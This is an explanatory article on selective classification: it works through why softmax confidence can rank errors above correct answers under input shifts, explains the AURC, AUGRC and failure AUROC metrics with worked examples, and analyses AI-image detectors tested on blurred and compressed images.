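# Why a classifier's softmax confidence can rank its errors above its correct answers when the inputs change

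## What is softmax confidence, and why does it usually work?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review, or "real" or "synthetic" for an image. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which produce a number for each class. Engineers commonly use the softmax function to rescale these numbers into values that behave like probabilities. They take the largest value as the classifier's confidence and have the system withhold its answer when that confidence is low. This works well on inputs that resemble the training data, but badly after certain changes to the inputs. In the worst cases, wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones, so withholding the low-confidence answers raises the error rate among the rest. Zheng and Seidman (2026), in *Post-hoc Selective Classification for Reliable Synthetic Image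 Detection*, found this in detectors of AI-generated images when they blurred the test images.

### From an image to a confidence

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network with a common design. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Most of the network turns the photograph into 512 numbers, called features. A final linear layer then computes ten weighted sums of those features, one for each class. These sums, called logits, can be of any size and either sign, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

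The softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The largest of the resulting values is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

With two classes the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose a detector gives an image a logit of 2.0 for "synthetic" and 0.5 for "real". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, their sum is 9.04, and the softmax values are 0.82 and 0.18. The detector predicts "synthetic" with an MSP of 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters here: adding ten to both would change nothing. Writing the difference as the logit gap, the two-class formula becomes

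MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

In a two-class classifier, a logit gap of 0 gives a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 gives 0.82, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. The MSP always rises with the gap, so it never falls below 0.5, and sorting images by MSP gives the same order as sorting them by logit gap.

### Abstaining, and why only the order counts

Selective classification means answering only when a confidence score reaches a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector above would abstain on the image with an MSP of 0.82 and leave it to a person or a slower program. The operator usually picks the threshold using labelled images kept out of training, to keep the selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) low without reducing coverage (the share of inputs answered) too much.

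As the threshold rises, the system drops images in order of increasing confidence. What matters is whether the wrong predictions stand near the front of that queue. The actual values of the scores are irrelevant, which is why one has to keep ranking apart from calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. The following six predictions fail that test badly:

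| Image | Confidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | correct |
| B | 0.98 | correct |
| C | 0.97 | correct |
| D | 0.96 | wrong |
| E | 0.95 | wrong |
| F | 0.94 | wrong |

The average confidence is 0.965 but the accuracy is 50%, so the classifier is poorly calibrated. Yet every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.965 keeps all the correct predictions and drops all the wrong ones. Conversely, a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and useless for abstention. If it gives every input a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, any threshold accepts either everything or nothing.

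A correction that raises or lowers all the scores without changing their order therefore cannot improve abstention, however much it improves calibration. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show formally that, at any given coverage, the system accepts the same inputs before and after such a correction.

### The evidence on familiar inputs

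The practice of using MSP this way owes most to two papers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers for images and text, split the test predictions into correct and wrong, and asked how well MSP told the two groups apart. Their measure was the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Some of their results:

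| Task | Classes | Error rate | Failure AUROC | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 45 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned, based on the averages in the last column, against treating a softmax value alone as a measure of confidence. A high average there does not by itself prove bad calibration, since even a calibrated classifier is wrong on some of the inputs to which it gives 0.9. But comparing softmax values between inputs was informative in every task they tried. The two-class task had the lowest failure AUROC, though its classifier was also very simple, so the number of classes may have had little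 to do with the low score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the ranking to decide when a classifier should abstain. They sorted a labelled sample by MSP and searched for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the selective risk met a target set by the user. The bound had only a 0.001 probability of failing. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1%, their classifier classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was harder. One network had an error rate of about 24% when it classified 96% of the images, and 4.7% when it classified 49%.

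The two papers established the score as the default baseline for deep networks, but neither claimed to have invented it. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe it as old folklore among users of neural networks and cite work on abstention from 1995 and 2000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still counted MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to surpass. Gogulapati measured a failure AUROC of 0.92 for it on CIFAR-10, with a classifier that was right on 92.9% of the test images. That result comes from a single training run on clean images, and Gogulapati limits the claim to in-distribution data, meaning data from the same distribution as the training set.

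### Why the order is usually right

Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that they knew of no rigorous explanation for MSP's success, but much of one can be built from older decision theory.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rule for abstaining when the true probabilities are known. The rule uses each class's posterior probability, which is the probability that the class is correct given the input. It predicts the most probable class and abstains if that class's posterior is below a threshold. This works because the largest posterior is the probability that the prediction is correct, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) explains. If a system answered an input with a 70% chance of being right but abstained on an equally common one with a 90% chance, swapping the two would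 reduce errors without changing coverage. Such a swap is always possible unless the system already accepts inputs in order of their chance of being right.

The threshold can be based on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.1, the expected loss from answering is one minus the probability of being right, so answering is better when that probability exceeds 0.9. The threshold can also be set to keep the selective risk below a cap or to meet a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule. They also showed that the rule doesn't need the probabilities themselves, only a score that puts the inputs in the same order.

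Nobody knows the true posteriors of photographs, so the softmax values have to stand in for them. Training gives some reason to trust the substitution. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax value that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that among images with a certain appearance a fraction η are synthetic, and the network gives "synthetic" a softmax value of p. The average loss on those images is

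−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p equals η. With η at 0.7, for instance, the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, against 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Both timidity and overconfidence carry a penalty, and a network with enough data and capacity should end up close to the posterior wherever the training images are dense.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that this assumption often fails in practice, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) attributes softmax overconfidence to the poor calibration of deep networks. But the result of Franc and colleagues implies that a network can be far too confident and still rank well, as long as its overconfidence does not reorder the inputs.

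A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its two largest logits are equal, so a tiny change can alter the prediction. If the softmax values of a two-class detector matched the posteriors, half of its predictions at the boundary would be wrong. The error rate would be 18% at a logit gap of 1.5, about 5% at a gap of 3, and about 0.25% at a gap of 6. Errors would therefore be concentrated where MSP is low. Some of them would be unavoidable for any classifier, because the inputs there are ambiguous.

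Errors in the estimated posteriors do the least damage where the classes overlap. Fumera and colleagues assumed, based on earlier experiments, that the estimates are nearly right where the classes are well separated and go wrong mainly where they overlap. They showed that even then Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class to recover some of the lost accuracy. However, such errors mostly change the order among inputs that were already doubtful, and seldom rank a very doubtful input above a clear one.

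### What changes when the inputs change

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, blurring an image doesn't change whether it is real or synthetic. Zheng and Seidman tested blurring, low resolution, JPEG compression, small adversarial perturbations (pixel changes computed to mislead the detector), images from generators absent from the training set, and images of unfamiliar subjects. Unfamiliar subjects count as covariate shift because the detector's classes are "real" and "synthetic", and a picture of an animal absent from the training set still belongs to one of them.

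Liang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from inputs whose true class the classifier doesn't include, such as a horse shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Every answer about the horse is wrong, so the system only has to detect that the input belongs to none of its classes and abstain. Under covariate shift, some answers are right, and a system that abstained on every unusual input would discard those too. The score has to separate correct answers from wrong ones among inputs that are all unusual. Success at detecting inputs from unknown classes, which MSP also has to some degree, is not evidence that a score can do this.

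Chow's argument, part of the case for MSP, still holds under a covariate shift. It depends on the posterior of each input, which by definition the shift doesn't change. Someone who knew the true posteriors could therefore rank blurred and sharp images by the same function and get the best possible order.

When the inputs change, the softmax values are no longer tied to those posteriors. Training lowers the average loss over the training images, so if none of them is blurred, that loss doesn't depend on how the network handles blur. Two networks could produce the same outputs on every sharp image, and so have the same training loss, yet give opposite answers with any level of confidence on blurred copies. The detectors of Zheng and Seidman misclassified only 2.4% and 1.5% of in-distribution images. Such low error rates are good evidence that training worked for the kinds of images it covered,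 but they barely constrain the network's estimates on other images.

Errors can also stop clustering near the decision boundary. An input from outside the training distribution may happen to land far from the boundary, and the exponential in the softmax then turns a large logit gap into near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, its mean confidence was 91%. With two classes, the MSP also cannot fall below 0.5, so it cannot mark a prediction as more likely wrong than right, although a classifier that has learned nothing about blur may well make many such predictions on blurred inputs.

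Rabanser and Papernot observe that ranking and calibration both typically get worse when the test distribution moves away from the training distribution. This degradation alone would make MSP uninformative and bring the failure AUROC down towards 0.5. The AUROC falls well below 0.5 only if the network's wrong predictions on the shifted inputs systematically lie further from the decision boundary than its correct ones.

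## How does a risk-coverage curve show that a score is worse than random?

In an inverted ranking, wrong predictions tend to receive higher confidence than correct ones. Detecting this requires labelled examples of the changed inputs, because an evaluator can't tell from confidence values alone which predictions were wrong. With the labels, the evaluator can draw a risk-coverage curve by plotting selective risk against coverage at every possible confidence threshold.

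### Building the curve

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets four wrong. When the predictions are sorted from most to least confident, the errors are at ranks 1, 2, 9 and 10. If a threshold accepts the k most confident predictions, the coverage is k/10 and the selective risk is the fraction of those k that are wrong.

| Rank k | Prediction | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
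|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | wrong | 2 | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| 3 | correct | 2 | 0.3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | correct | 2 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 5 | correct | 2 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| 6 | correct | 2 | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| 7 | correct | 2 | 0.7 | 0.286 |
| 8 | correct | 2 | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 0.9 | 0.333 |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 1.0 | 0.400 |

The last two columns give the curve. Its right end is always the overall error rate, here 0.4, because at full coverage the classifier answers everything. The average of the last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. The ten risks add up to 5.169, so the AURC is 0.517. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed this average as a measure of confidence scores in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), and Zheng and Seidman compute it the same way, by sorting, accumulating and averaging.

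AURC calculations differ between papers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the plotted range, which would give 0.497 in the example instead of 0.517. This difference shrinks as the number of predictions grows, but AURCs from small test sets are comparable only if the evaluators calculated them the same way.

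Tied scores also affect the AURC. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class logit gap above about 17 produces an MSP of exactly 1, so a very confident classifier can give many images the same score. If the software leaves tied images in file order, the AURC depends on the file names. Gogulapati avoids this by using the risk expected under a random order within each tied group.

### What the best, worst and random orders give

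Let r be the error rate at full coverage. If the predictions are ranked at random, on average a fraction r of the first k predictions are wrong, for any k. The expected curve is therefore a horizontal line at height r, and the expected AURC is r. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective classification to identifying molecules, uses this line as its baseline.

A perfect order puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. The risk is then zero until the coverage reaches 1 − r, where the correct predictions run out. Beyond that point, at coverage c, the accepted errors make up c − (1 − r) of all the inputs, and the risk is that amount divided by c. Adding up the area from 1 − r to 1 gives

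perfect AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Geifman and colleagues derived this formula as a large-sample approximation. For a classifier with an error rate of about 29% on 10,000 test images, it differed from the exact sum by 0.00002.

The worst order puts all the errors first. The risk is 1 up to coverage r and r/c after that, so

worst AURC = r − r ln r

| Error rate r | Perfect order | Random order (average) | Worst order |
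|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.661 |
| 0.495 | 0.150 | 0.495 | 0.843 |

The last row applies to blurred images, where both of Zheng and Seidman's detectors had an error rate of 0.495. Even a perfect score would have given them an AURC of about 0.150. The table also shows why an AURC means little without the error rate. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that an AURC of 0.05 can come from an ideal score on one classifier and a random score on another. The first classifier would have to be wrong 30% of the time and the second 5%.

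### Why an AURC above the error rate does not prove an inverted ranking

A score's AURC can exceed the error rate even when the score ranks correct answers against errors no worse than chance. In the ten-prediction example, the AURC is 0.517 and the error rate is 0.4. The six correct and four wrong predictions form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Each correct prediction has lower confidence than the errors at ranks 1 and 2 and higher confidence than those at ranks 9 and 10, so the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs. The failure AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, which is chance.

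The two measures disagree because AURC counts a confident error many times. The error at rank 1 is part of all ten prefixes, and in the first of them it is the only prediction. The error at rank 10 enters only the last prefix, as one prediction among ten. In general, with N predictions, an error at rank k adds

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC. The four errors in the example add 0.293, 0.193, 0.021 and 0.010, so the first two account for 94% of the total.

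*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for large samples, AURC is an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − u), where u is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weights average 1 over all predictions, so a random order gives an AURC of r. But they are very uneven. An error in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69, and the most confident tenth of the predictions carries a third of the total weight.

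Failure AUROC gives the same weight to a change in order at any rank. When an error moves up one place past a correct prediction, one more pair is in the wrong order, which always lowers failure AUROC by 1/24 in the example. The same move raises the AURC by 0.1 if the error goes from rank 2 to rank 1, but by only 0.011 if it goes from rank 10 to rank 9.

AURC can therefore be misleading in either direction. If the four errors were at ranks 4 to 7, the failure AUROC would still be 0.5, but the AURC would be 0.307, well below the error rate. If the error at rank 4 then swapped places with the correct answer at rank 3, the failure AUROC would fall to 0.46, slightly worse than random, but the AURC would be 0.340, which would still look better than random.

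A large enough AURC does settle the matter, though. Suppose someone wants the highest AURC they can get without letting the failure AUROC fall below 0.5. Moves near the top of the order add more to the AURC than the same moves near the bottom take away, so the best arrangement is the one in the example, with half the errors at the very top and half at the very bottom. For a large sample this gives

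r + (r/2) ln((1 − r/2) / (r/2)) + (1 − r) ln(1 − r/2)

At an error rate of 0.495, the limit is about 0.627. An AURC between 0.495 and 0.627 is compatible with a failure AUROC of 0.5 or more, but a higher AURC requires an inverted ranking. Both of Zheng and Seidman's detectors exceeded 0.627 on blurred images. At an error rate of 0.05, the limit is 0.118, more than twice the error rate, so an accurate classifier's AURC can exceed its error rate by a much larger factor without an inverted ranking.

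### Other ways to summarise the order

Several other measures try to separate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the classifier. In large samples their reference values are:

| Measure | Perfect order | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) | r |
| Excess AURC | 0 | −(1 − r) ln(1 − r) |
| Normalised AURC | 0 | 1 |
| Failure AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUGRC | r²/2 | r/2 |

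**Excess AURC** is the AURC minus its value under a perfect order. Geifman and colleagues introduced it to make results comparable across problems. A perfect order always has an excess AURC of zero, but the value for a random score depends on the error rate. It is 0.049 when the error rate is 5% and 0.345 when it is 49.5%. A score with an excess AURC of 0.049 is therefore no better than random at the first error rate but very good at the second.

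**Normalised AURC**, which Cattelan and Silva proposed, divides the excess AURC by the excess that a random score would have:

normalised AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (r − perfect AURC)

After normalisation, a perfect order gives 0 and a random order gives 1 on average, whatever the error rate. In the ten-prediction example, the best possible AURC is 0.113, so the normalised value is (0.517 − 0.113) / (0.4 − 0.113), or 1.41. This is far above 1 even though the failure AUROC is exactly 0.5, because normalising does not change the heavy weight on confident errors. The normalised value also does not show how accurate the classifier is, and its maximum still depends on the error rate. The worst order gives about 2.0 at an error rate of 0.495 and about 4.1 at 0.05, so a value of 1.5 is a more extreme failure for the less accurate classifier.

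Cattelan and Silva's measure is easy to confuse with the "normalized AURC-α" that Liang and colleagues report. Theirs is the area under the curve from zero coverage up to a coverage of α, divided by α, which gives the average selective risk at low coverages. They chose it because users in fields such as medicine often care more about low risk than about high coverage. A random score gets r on this measure, and when α is 1 the measure is the ordinary AURC. A value of 0.6 would beat chance on Cattelan and Silva's scale, but on Liang and colleagues' it would mean that 60% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over those coverages.

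Failure AUROC is the most direct test for an inverted ranking, because it counts the pairs in which a correct answer ranks above an error. It doesn't show the error rate or where in the order the misplaced errors are. A score that ranks 1% of the errors above everything else and the other 99% below every correct answer has a failure AUROC of 0.99, although its most confident answers are all wrong.

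**AUGRC**, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalised risk is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The only change from selective risk is the denominator, which stays at N instead of shrinking with the number of accepted inputs. An error at rank k then adds (N − k + 1)/N², a weight that falls in a straight line from the top of the order to the bottom. Traub and colleagues derive

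AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × r(1 − r) + r²/2

AUGRC is the probability that the first of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong and has the higher confidence.

The formula implies that AUGRC exceeds r/2 exactly when the failure AUROC is below 0.5, so unlike AURC, it doesn't falsely indicate an inverted ranking. In the ten-prediction example, AUGRC is 0.22, exactly the average for a random order of ten predictions with four errors. Like AURC, it should be reported with the error rate, because a low value can come from good ranking or from high accuracy. Its even weighting can also hide a cluster of errors among the most confident predictions.

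Researchers disagree about whether confident errors deserve the extra weight. Traub and colleagues think AURC gives them far too much. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained with an additional output for abstaining against a score that averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. The first had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but the second had the better AURC because of a few confident errors. The first four of the 446 errors produced all the peaks in the curve up to a coverage of about 0.27. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so some of the mistakes may have been the annotators'. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

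Cattelan and Silva want to keep a measure that rises and falls with AURC. They argue that tuning a score for failure AUROC is a different problem from lowering the error rate among accepted answers. They have a point, because an operator who accepts only the most confident 10% of inputs suffers more from an error at the top of the ranking than from one in the middle. However, AURC averages over every coverage with equal weight, including some too small for almost anyone to use. Someone who knows roughly what coverage they need will learn more from the selective risk at that coverage than from any of the averages. Failure AUROC is the right number for checking whether a ranking is inverted. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), a study of diagnosis under dataset shift, reports both AURC and AUGRC, which at least lets readers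 notice when the two disagree.

### Reading the shape of the curve

As the operator raises the threshold, the operating point moves from right to left along the curve. The selective risk falls if the predictions dropped at a step are wrong more often than the ones that stay, and rises if they are right more often.

With a good score, risk falls over most of the curve as coverage decreases. Geifman and colleagues plotted such a curve for MSP on CIFAR-100, where risk fell from about 0.29 at full coverage to about 0.06 at half coverage. If the curve stays near its starting height, the score carries little information about errors, and abstaining reduces coverage with little reduction in risk.

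If risk rises steadily as coverage falls, the system is rejecting predictions that are more often correct than the ones it keeps, as Zheng and Seidman found under blur. This is the clearest visual sign of an inverted ranking. The curve also distinguishes scores that have the same AURC above r, where one has errors outranking correct answers throughout and the other has only a few errors at the top.

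When only a few errors rank at the top, the curve is low almost everywhere but rises sharply at the smallest coverages. Suppose 500 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and five of those errors have the highest confidence while the other 495 have the lowest. The risk is 1 for the first five predictions, but it falls to 5% by the hundredth and 0.5% by the thousandth. The failure AUROC is 0.99, yet those five errors raise the AURC from 0.0013 to 0.0055. They wouldn't matter to an operator working at 50% coverage, but one who accepted only the ten most confident answers would find half of them wrong. Liang and colleagues observed such spikes when they mixed ordinary images with ones from unknown classes.

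The ten-prediction example has a different, U-shaped curve. Raising the threshold first removes the two least confident errors, which lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.25. It then removes only correct predictions, and the risk rises to 1. The same score is therefore useful at 80% coverage but harmful at 20%, where every remaining prediction is wrong. Likewise, when the curves of two scores cross, neither score is better at every coverage, and Cattelan and Silva note that AURC does not show this.

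Pooling predictions can also change the curve's shape. The Pap smear study trained five classifiers on different parts of its data and recalibrated each separately. Merging their predictions into one curve gave a different AURC from averaging the five classifiers' AURCs, because a confidence of 0.9 from one classifier did not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Similarly, a curve for a mixture of sharp and blurred images depends on how the two groups' confidences interleave, as well as on the order within each group.

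### How much could be chance

A random score gives an AURC of r only on average. With a limited test set, some random orders give an AURC above r and others below it, so an evaluator needs to know how much an AURC can differ from r by chance.

The weights of Zhou and colleagues provide an answer. In a large sample they have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A random order amounts to dealing out these weights at random to the rN errors, and the AURC is the sum of the weights they receive, divided by N. The variance of that sum is about rN(1 − r), so the standard error of the AURC is approximately

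√(r(1 − r)/N)

At an error rate of 0.495, the standard error is 0.050 for 100 images, 0.016 for 1,000 and 0.005 for 10,000. An AURC of 0.52 would be unremarkable with 1,000 images but hard to explain by chance with 10,000. In the ten-prediction example, the standard error is 0.15, so the AURC of 0.517 is less than one standard error above the error rate of 0.4. The approximation is rough for samples that small, partly because a few large weights make extremely high values more common by chance than equally extreme low ones.

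This standard error applies to a random order with a given number of errors. It can help rule out chance, but it is not a margin of error for the AURC of a score that carries information. Zhou and colleagues show that AURC estimates from finite samples are biased in general, although they converge on the true value as the sample grows.

Under a random order, failure AUROC has a standard error of about 1/√(12Nr(1 − r)) for N images and an error rate of r. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.018 at an error rate of 0.495 but 0.065 at an error rate of 0.02, because there are only 20 errors to compare with the correct answers. Inversion is therefore easiest to confirm when the classifier fails often, which is also when inversion does the most harm.

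The left end of a curve is much less certain than its overall area. The first point is always 0 or 1 because it depends on a single prediction. If the order is random, the selective risk among the k most confident predictions has a standard error of about √(r(1 − r)/k), as long as k is a small part of the sample. For an error rate of r = 0.495, that is 0.1 at k = 25 and 0.05 at k = 100. On a test set of 1,000 images, every point to the left of 2.5% coverage uses fewer than 25 predictions, so swings of 10 percentage points are normal there. Neighbouring points also share most of their predictions, so one early error raises a whole stretch of the curve and can make chance variation look like a trend. A rise that begins at high coverage and continues over hundreds of images is much stronger evidence of an inverted ranking than a spike at the left edge.

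## In which experiment did softmax confidence do worse than random?

Zheng and Seidman saw a rise of this kind on blurred images. They trained two detectors of AI-generated images, tested each on seven sets of images, and used MSP as the confidence score. Blur was the only change that clearly inverted the ranking. JPEG compression reduced accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, but the ranking stayed good.

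### The data, the detectors and the six shifts

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *GenImage*, a public collection of about 1.33 million real and 1.35 million synthetic images. The real images are ImageNet's photographs, which cover 1,000 subjects such as samoyeds and lighthouses. Eight image generators produced the synthetic images of the same subjects. Each subject has about as many real as synthetic images, so a detector can't do well just by recognising what a picture shows.

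Zheng and Seidman trained their detectors on 50 of these subjects, which they call semantic classes. The synthetic training images came from two of the older generators, ADM and BigGAN. ADM is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that learns to recognise its output. GenImage contains 162 training images per subject from each of these two generators, so the detectors were trained on at most 16,200 synthetic images.

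The two detectors were a ResNet50, a convolutional network that applies small filters across the image, and a Swin-T, a transformer that compares patches of the image within local windows. Both had ordinary supervised training, and Zheng and Seidman left them unchanged for all the tests. If both fail in the same way, the cause is less likely to be something specific to one architecture, although it could still be the training images, which were the same for both.

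The in-distribution test set used the same subjects and sources as the training data. Each of the other six differed from it in one respect:

- Blur: a Gaussian filter averaged each pixel with its neighbours, with a standard deviation σ chosen at random between 3 and 5. This removes fine texture.
- Low resolution: the shorter side of the image shrank to between 64 and 96 pixels.
- JPEG: compression at a quality setting between 30 and 70, where lower values discard more detail.
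- FGSM: the fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the detector's loss. The shifts ranged from 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness scale. Zheng and Seidman computed them against the ResNet50 and gave the same altered images to the Swin-T.
- Unseen subjects: real, ADM and BigGAN images of the other 950 subjects.
- Unseen generators: synthetic images from Midjourney, Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, showing the 50 familiar subjects.

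### Similar accuracy, opposite rankings

The error rates and AURCs below come from Zheng and Seidman's paper. The normalised AURCs (0 is perfect, 1 is random) are calculated from those numbers with Cattelan and Silva's formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Test images | ResNet50 error rate | ResNet50 AURC | ResNet50 normalised AURC (calculated) | Swin-T error rate | Swin-T AURC | Swin-T normalised AURC (calculated) |
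|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.0242 | not published | – | 0.0150 | not published | – |
| Blur | 0.4950 | 0.7276 | 1.67 | 0.4950 | 0.6535 | 1.46 |
| JPEG | 0.4783 | 0.1922 | 0.16 | 0.4792 | 0.1857 | 0.14 |
| FGSM | 0.4767 | 0.4795 | 1.01 | 0.3975 | 0.3023 | 0.69 |
| Low resolution | 0.5000 | 0.3817 | 0.66 | 0.4875 | 0.4167 | 0.79 |
| Unseen generators | 0.4850 | 0.3684 | 0.66 | 0.4669 | 0.3480 | 0.65 |
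| Unseen subjects | 0.0732 | 0.0147 | 0.17 | 0.0341 | 0.0047 | 0.12 |
| Even mixture of all seven | 0.3618 | 0.3563 | 0.98 | 0.3393 | 0.3347 | 0.98 |

Averaged over all coverages, 73% of the ResNet50's answers on blurred images were wrong, compared with 49.5% at full coverage, when it answered everything. On compressed images the average was 19%, compared with 47.8% at full coverage. With a suitable threshold, the ResNet50 would still have been useful on compressed images, but raising the threshold on blurred images increased its error rate. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, because the two error rates at full coverage are less than two percentage points apart. The Swin-T followed the same pattern.

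Zheng and Seidman don't give failure AUROCs, but their AURCs limit the possible values. The upper limit corresponds to errors split between the two ends of the order, as in the ten-prediction example, and the lower limit to errors in a single block. The published AURCs imply a failure AUROC under blur between 0.06 and 0.30 for the ResNet50 and between 0.12 and 0.45 for the Swin-T. Both detectors therefore had an inverted ranking on the blurred images, however their errors were arranged. Under JPEG compression, the failure AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the ResNet50 and between 0.87 and 0.98 for the Swin-T.

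Zheng and Seidman's plots of the scores are consistent with this. On blurred images, wrong predictions generally scored higher than correct ones in both detectors. For the Swin-T, Zheng and Seidman plotted the difference between the two softmax values, which ranks images in the same order as MSP when there are two classes. For the ResNet50, they plotted the larger logit, a different score that had almost the same AURC as MSP under blur.

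The remaining shifts fall between these extremes. On unseen subjects, both detectors stayed accurate and MSP ranked their predictions well, so unfamiliar content alone did little harm. On low-resolution images and unseen generators, accuracy dropped to about 50% and MSP was less useful. For the ResNet50, abstaining on low-resolution images lowered the average risk from 50% to 38%, while a perfect score would have lowered it to 15%. An AURC in this middle range doesn't determine whether the failure AUROC is above or below chance. For the Swin-T on low-resolution images, the failure AUROC could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80.

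### Which results could be chance?

Zheng and Seidman describe MSP as worse than a random score on both blurred and FGSM images, because the ResNet50's AURC exceeded its error rate. The excess was 0.2326 for blur but only 0.0028 for FGSM. They published no error bars for MSP, so judging whether the FGSM excess could be noise requires an estimate of how many images each test set contained.

GenImage's structure suggests a total of about 1,200 test images. Zhu and colleagues set aside six test images per subject from each of two generators, ADM and BigGAN, which gives 600 synthetic images for fifty subjects. They set aside about as many real images.

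The published error rates fit a test set of 1,200 images. For the in-distribution, blur, low-resolution, FGSM and JPEG sets, all ten error rates equal a multiple of 1/1,200 rounded to four decimals. For example, the blur figure is 594/1,200, and the ResNet50's in-distribution figure is 29/1,200. Only about one in eight four-decimal numbers matches such a multiple, so ten out of ten is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Counting images the same way gives 2,600 for unseen generators, since one version of Stable Diffusion has eight test images per subject instead of six. Both published rates for that set fit this count too. The count for unseen subjects is 22,800, but a set that large would fit any four-decimal rate.

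With 1,200 images and an error rate near 50%, the AURC of a random order has a standard error of about 0.014. The FGSM excess is a fifth of that, so it is no evidence that MSP did worse than random on those images. The AURC would be compatible with a failure AUROC anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. We can conclude only that, measured by AURC, MSP was about as useful as a random number for ranking the ResNet50's predictions there. The Swin-T did better on the same images, perhaps because the perturbations were aimed at the ResNet50.

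Under blur, the ResNet50's AURC was 16 standard errors above its error rate and the Swin-T's was 11 above. If this many images were ranked at random, failure AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.017, so even the Swin-T's upper limit of 0.45 is three standard errors below chance. The particular choice of test images can't plausibly explain the inversion in either detector. These calculations don't cover differences between training runs. A second ResNet50, trained on the same data from another random starting point, might behave differently on blurred images, and Zheng and Seidman report results for only one detector of each architecture.

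### What happens when the conditions are mixed

A deployed detector may receive ordinary, blurred and compressed images in the same stream and apply one threshold to all of them. Zheng and Seidman therefore also pooled the seven test sets, weighting the images so that each set counted equally. If the sets had the sizes estimated above, then without the weights, images of unseen subjects would have made up 73% of the pool, and their low error rate would have hidden most of the problem.

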